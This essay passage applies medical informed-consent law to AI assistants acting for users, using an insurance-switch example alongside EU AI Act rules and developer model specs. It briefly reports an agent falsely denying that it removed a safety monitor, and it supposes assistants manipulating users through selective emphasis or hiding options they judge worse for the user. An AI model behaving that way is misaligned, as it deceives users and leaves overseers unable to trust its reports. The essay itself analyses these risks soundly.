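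Suppose the insurance user has told the assistant that the family is planning a baby. The user also still resents a company that once refused to pay a claim by the user's mother, and that company owns the new insurer. The three standards then require different disclosures.

| Fact about the switch | Professional | Reasonable person | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premiums and both deductibles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
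| The insurer no longer sells the old policy | Depends on custom | Yes | Yes |
| The switch loses money once the year's bills pass $3,520 | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| A birth next year would probably leave the family $3,480 worse off | Probably not | Yes, for someone planning a baby | Yes |
| The new insurer belongs to the company that refused the mother's claim | No | No | Yes |

The professional standard, which judges disclosure by custom, suits AI assistants badly. Doctors belong to a licensed profession that has debated its customs for decades, but the custom among AI assistants is whatever a few companies have recently released, at present often a single line naming a command. A developer could defend a poor explanation by showing that its competitors' are just as poor. Courts could borrow the customs of human insurance brokers for this example, but an agent that also books flights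 and edits files would need a different profession's customs for each task.

The usual objections to the subjective standard are that doctors can't know what a particular patient would want to be told, and that an injured patient will always claim they would have wanted to hear about the risk. Both objections are weaker when the standard is applied to an assistant, because it may have read years of the user's messages and its records can show what it knew at the time.

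But an assistant can use the same knowledge to choose whatever will persuade the user, as the stock experiment showed. A sensible rule would let it use personal information to add facts to the reasonable person's list but never to remove any. If it knows about the baby, it should mention what a birth would cost, and even if it knows that the user hates detail, it should still say that the user can't get the old policy back. It should also be tactful about what it has inferred. A user who has told nobody about a pregnancy may be alarmed to find it in an insurance comparison, so the assistant could list a birth as one of several events that would use up the deductible.

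Developers already have rules similar to both standards, but for interpreting requests rather than for disclosure. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". The October 2026 edition adds guidance on using past chats and memories, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

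### Material risks

Doctors must disclose material risks because the patient will bear them and usually can't discover them alone. The insurance user is in the same position, so this duty should carry over. It needn't be equally demanding for every action, and for a price comparison there may be nothing worth disclosing. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues point out that medicine requires more information as the risk of harm grows, and they recommend the same for AI.

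Some risks depend on who carries out the plan. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a jury to hear that a surgeon hadn't told his patient how little experience he had with a difficult brain operation. An assistant may likewise misread a policy or cancel the wrong one, so a user deciding whether to let it act has good reason to want to know how often it makes such mistakes.

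A developer can give a more reliable failure rate than most surgeons can, because its system may have handled 100,000 policies, while a surgeon may have performed an operation only twelve times. But the figure may go out of date when the developer changes the model, and an average can hide poor performance on unusual policies. For an irreversible step, the assistant should also show the user the page that states the deductible, so they can check the most important fact.

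### Alternatives, including doing nothing

A patient who hears about only one treatment can refuse it but can't really choose or negotiate over alternatives. Menon and colleagues report that the American Medical Association expects doctors to describe other treatments and invite questions, and that patients more often negotiate than refuse outright.

Doing nothing also has risks. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman had declined a test for cervical cancer, and her doctor hadn't explained the danger of going without it. She died of the disease at 30. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty can include explaining the risks of refusing. Similarly, if the current insurer is about to raise its premium, an assistant that presents keeping the old policy as the safe choice has left out a risk of keeping it.

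The reason for this duty also applies to an AI, but the duty needs a limit that doctors rarely need. A surgeon may know of three reasonable treatments, but an assistant could list two hundred policies. The user would have to rely on the assistant's ranking anyway, and a long list can make a poor recommendation look well researched. For most approvals, it would be enough to describe three options: the one the assistant recommends, doing nothing, and the one that would suit someone with different priorities. In the example, the third might be a policy with a $3,000 deductible.

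The assistant should also say where it looked. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a developer tells a shop's assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers who ask about them towards the shop's own products. OpenAI considered it right for the model to comply. Customers probably expect this on a shop's own website, but they wouldn't expect a household assistant to search only one insurer's policies without telling them. If the assistant disclosed this, they could look elsewhere.

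### The adviser's own interests

John Moore had a rare leukemia, and in 1976 his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, the doctor had already arranged to use part of it for research. For the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood and other tissue because he believed his health required it. The university patented a cell line developed from his cells, and the doctor acquired shares in a company that planned to make money from it.

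In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any research or financial interest, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their medical judgment. This duty applied even though removing the spleen was a recognized treatment for Moore's disease. A doctor with such an interest may order an extra test without realizing why, and a patient who knows about the interest can discount the advice or ask someone else.

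An AI system owns no shares, but its developer has commercial interests, and the company that offers the assistant to users may have them too. Suppose an insurer pays the developer $80 for each family that switches to it, and a slight change of wording raises the proportion who agree from 20 to 22 percent. Among a million families, the new wording would produce 20,000 more switches and earn the developer another $1.6 million. A human broker who used it with 500 clients would gain ten switches and $800. No single family could detect the difference in either case, but the developer has far more reason to look for such wording and enough data to find it.

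So the duty should carry over, but disclosure alone is probably too weak. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and colleagues had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt that exaggerating was fair once they had given a warning.

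A better rule would require disclosure and also forbid the payment from affecting the recommendation. OpenAI adopted something close to this for its own sales in 2025, when its Model Spec barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The approved reply compares the plans and says the free one may be enough, while the rejected reply urges the user to upgrade. A model could still recommend a paid plan that clearly suited the user's goals and circumstances. The ban did not cover sales by other businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which would include the insurer.

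An assistant can't disclose an interest it doesn't know about. If a developer has trained it by rewarding answers that users approve of, the resulting bias towards approval won't appear in any contract. But the developer knows what it rewarded, so this part of the duty should fall on the developer, which could publish that information once for everyone.

### Answering questions

Doctors have a duty to answer patients' questions, which lets patients get information that nobody thought to volunteer. An assistant can meet this duty more fully than a doctor, because it can answer at any hour and explain the same point ten times without losing patience. It also can't use lack of time as an excuse, as doctors often do.

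An assistant needs to answer the question the user asked. If a user asks whether there is a catch, the assistant should mention the $7,000 deductible and the loss of the old policy, without adding another dozen reasons to switch. A large number of claims can be persuasive, so an assistant that answered each question with more arguments for switching would gradually wear down the user's doubts.

Users also need honest answers about what the agent has done, but they may not get them. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied removing a safety monitor. Activity logs that the agent can't edit would provide a check that doesn't depend on its honesty.

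A duty to answer questions can't replace the duty to volunteer information, because people don't always ask. Menon and colleagues observe that a patient may question a mammogram closely if it shows a possible tumor but ask nothing if it shows none. The insurance user has just heard about saving $2,520, and welcome news like that doesn't prompt questions.

A second opinion from another AI assistant is less useful than one from another doctor. Doctors usually differ in training and experience, but two assistants may run on the same model and repeat the same mistake. The assistant could instead refer the user to the insurer's documents or a human broker.

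### Licenses, liability and loyalty

Patients have protections beyond a doctor's willingness to disclose. A doctor needs a license and can lose it, and an injured patient can sue. Menon and colleagues add that doctors also regulate one another informally. Senior doctors correct trainees who explain things badly, and doctors who treat patients disrespectfully can lose their colleagues' respect. Computer scientists have no comparable system.

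The law professor Daniel Solove makes a similar complaint on TeachPrivacy, the website of Solove's training company. Solove quotes a colleague, Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, to put another person's interests first because that person has to trust the fiduciary.

Solove would extend the idea to companies that hold people's data, treating them as "information fiduciaries". Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online services already met the definition, Solove argued for such duties in a 2004 book, and Jack Balkin developed the idea in 2016. The central duty is loyalty. In the version Solove quotes from Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, a company must not design digital tools or process data in ways that go against the best interests of the people who trust it.

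A developer that tells users about the $80 commission has satisfied *Moore*, even if it also trained the assistant to find the wording that sells the most policies. A duty of loyalty would forbid that training. An insurer that paid the developer to steer users might also be liable. Solove cites *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence, and suggests that similar liability could apply to companies that help others breach their duties.

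In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A doctor may also work for a profitable hospital, but their income doesn't usually depend on holding patients' attention. The objection shows that a duty of loyalty to users would be costly for some businesses, which may be a reason to want one. But a court would struggle to enforce that duty against a company whose main product violated it.

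A duty to act in the user's "best interests" could also be used to justify concealment. An assistant that decided the family was better off with the old policy might hide the cheaper one from the user and consider that loyal. Doctors once reasoned in much the same way. A duty of loyalty therefore has to come with a duty of candor, so that the assistant can advise against switching but can't conceal the cheaper policy.

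Advising millions of people creates a problem that loyalty to each user doesn't solve. If an assistant correctly advises a million healthy families to move to high-deductible policies, the families who stay in the more generous ones will be sicker on average, and their premiums will probably rise. A family doesn't need to understand this effect before it can consent, so it seems a matter for insurance regulators rather than for the approval request.

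Scale also has advantages. A developer can correct an error for every user at once, whereas a medical school has to retrain doctors one at a time. A regulator could also present the same assistant with thousands of invented families and compare what it told them, which nobody can do with a surgeon. The regulator could therefore check in advance whether an AI meets some duties that courts can enforce only after an injury.

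### When explanation becomes a formality

Medicine's duty to explain has often turned into a duty to obtain a signature. Menon and colleagues admit that every member of their research team has signed a multi-page form at the dentist's without reading it. Their account of how this happens goes roughly as follows:

1. The law requires doctors to explain, so hospitals need evidence that they did.
2. A signed form is convenient evidence.
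3. Lawyers then add rare complications and protective language, because the form may have to stand up in court.
4. The form becomes too long and difficult for most patients, who sign it anyway.

Privacy policies satisfy the law, but most people click "I agree" without reading them. Menon and colleagues expect that AI explanations could also satisfy the law without informing people. They cite a study in which researchers wrote rules for AI explanations alongside the explanations themselves, and found it easy to write a poor explanation that met the letter of the rules.

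For an AI agent, the equivalent of a signed form is a log showing that the explanation appeared on screen and the user clicked "approve". A developer could rely on this log after a family lost $17,400, though it shows almost nothing about what the family understood. Laws that add more duties of disclosure may also make the text above the button longer.

Menon and colleagues still think it is worth requiring explanations. People can learn even from a partial explanation that they have a choice, and giving them one respects their ability to make it. Developers who expect to have to explain a system may also build one that is easier to explain. The argument about choice is convincing for a one-time decision but weaker for the fiftieth request of an afternoon, when the explanation is mostly a nuisance.

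Regulators could ask companies for evidence that users understand what they are told. Consent rules in medicine have mostly left this to informal checks. A developer could ask a random sample of users who had just approved cancelling a policy whether they could get it back. If 40 percent wrongly thought they could, the explanation would have failed, even if its text was complete. Regulators would need to choose the questions, because a developer that wrote its own test could make it easy.

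### European law

The EU has rules on both manipulation and explanation. Its AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques under conditions that include actual or likely significant harm. These conditions are much the same as those in the 2023 text that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the website Agent Liability EU. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

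The European Commission has published guidelines on what the ban covers. They aren't binding, and Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. In its summary of the guidelines, another firm, DLA Piper (2025), writes that the ban can apply to a system that uses manipulative techniques even if nobody intended to deceive. It adds that the ban doesn't cover "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works.

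The first point helps with an assistant that learned in training to write crowded explanations, because regulators would not have to prove what anyone at the company wanted. The second resembles the test of whether an influence would still work if it were disclosed. If an assistant said that it was recommending the switch because the user asked to cut costs, and disclosed that the insurer pays a commission, it would have a good claim to be persuading lawfully. Wiggin, also a law firm, lists other considerations, including the user's consent and whether the design undermines autonomy. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this ban, too, covers only influence that goes beyond lawful persuasion.

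An unfair explanation can still be legal if it doesn't cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* counts financial harm, and says that regulators should consider the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the person's vulnerability. An irreversible cancellation that cost a chronically ill family $17,400, repeated across thousands of households, would therefore count as significant harm much more easily than a single loss of $3,480. But if an assistant manipulated a healthy family into a policy that happened to save them money, there would be no significant harm and so no breach. Medical consent is stricter, because an operation without valid consent wrongs the patient even if it goes well.

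The rules on explanation mostly concern decisions that somebody else makes about a person. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person must receive an intelligible account of how the system used their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be.

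Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions made with high-risk systems, and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists pricing health insurance as a high-risk use. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Because the right covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before then.

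If an insurer's AI had set the family's premium at $620, these rights might help them find out why and challenge it. The rights are much less useful for deciding whether to approve the switch, because the user makes that decision and needs the explanation beforehand. A user who told an agent to choose and buy a policy on its own might have a better claim under the GDPR, but it is unclear whether a decision someone delegates to their own assistant counts as a decision about them.

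Other transparency duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment didn't change this date. One of these duties requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the AI to explain what it proposes to do.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's rules require more of an explanation than European law does. The 2025 Model Spec prohibits a model from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. This applies even if no one is harmed. An assistant would break the rule if it mentioned the deductible only once among thirty advantages to gain approval.

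The words "its own" leave a large gap, because businesses that build on the models have wide freedom to set an agenda for them. The 2025 edition gives the example of a model that argues against affirmative action because a developer told it to, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The edition also added a stricter rule for settings where people expect objectivity, especially ChatGPT. In those settings, outside customization must not introduce omissions that undermine informed opinions. This rule may or may not apply to an insurer's assistant, depending on how the insurer presents it.

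The same edition required a model and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", covering what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes dates, a hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. OpenAI warned that asking about every trivial action could teach users to confirm automatically. Agreeing to a scope resembles consenting to a plan, but the scope lists the plan's limits and not necessarily its risks. A user could approve the $4,000 without knowing that the fares were non-refundable.

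The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and is unsure of, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively, though Constantin notes that it can take a side when asked.

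According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and can raise these. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. So an assistant would still have to ask for approval even if it was sure the user would accept the switch on reflection.

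Mowshowitz considers the new edition much like the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases. Deciding how prominently to mention the deductible is one of those cases. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. A user who turns off such warnings makes a choice, much as a patient does by declining the details. But under the 2025 hierarchy, which Mowshowitz found essentially unchanged, developers can also override rules at that level, so they could turn off the warnings without the user having chosen it.

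Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. It is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Its main aim is to keep people in control. This aim supports having an assistant ask for approval and accept a refusal, but it doesn't settle how much someone must understand to be in control. A user may be able to stop the cancellation at any moment, but has no reason to if they don't know that the old policy can't be restored.

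These documents also describe what companies want their models to do, which isn't always what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A company can rewrite its rules at any time. A user harmed by an explanation that broke those rules would probably find it much harder to win compensation than a patient whose doctor had concealed a risk.
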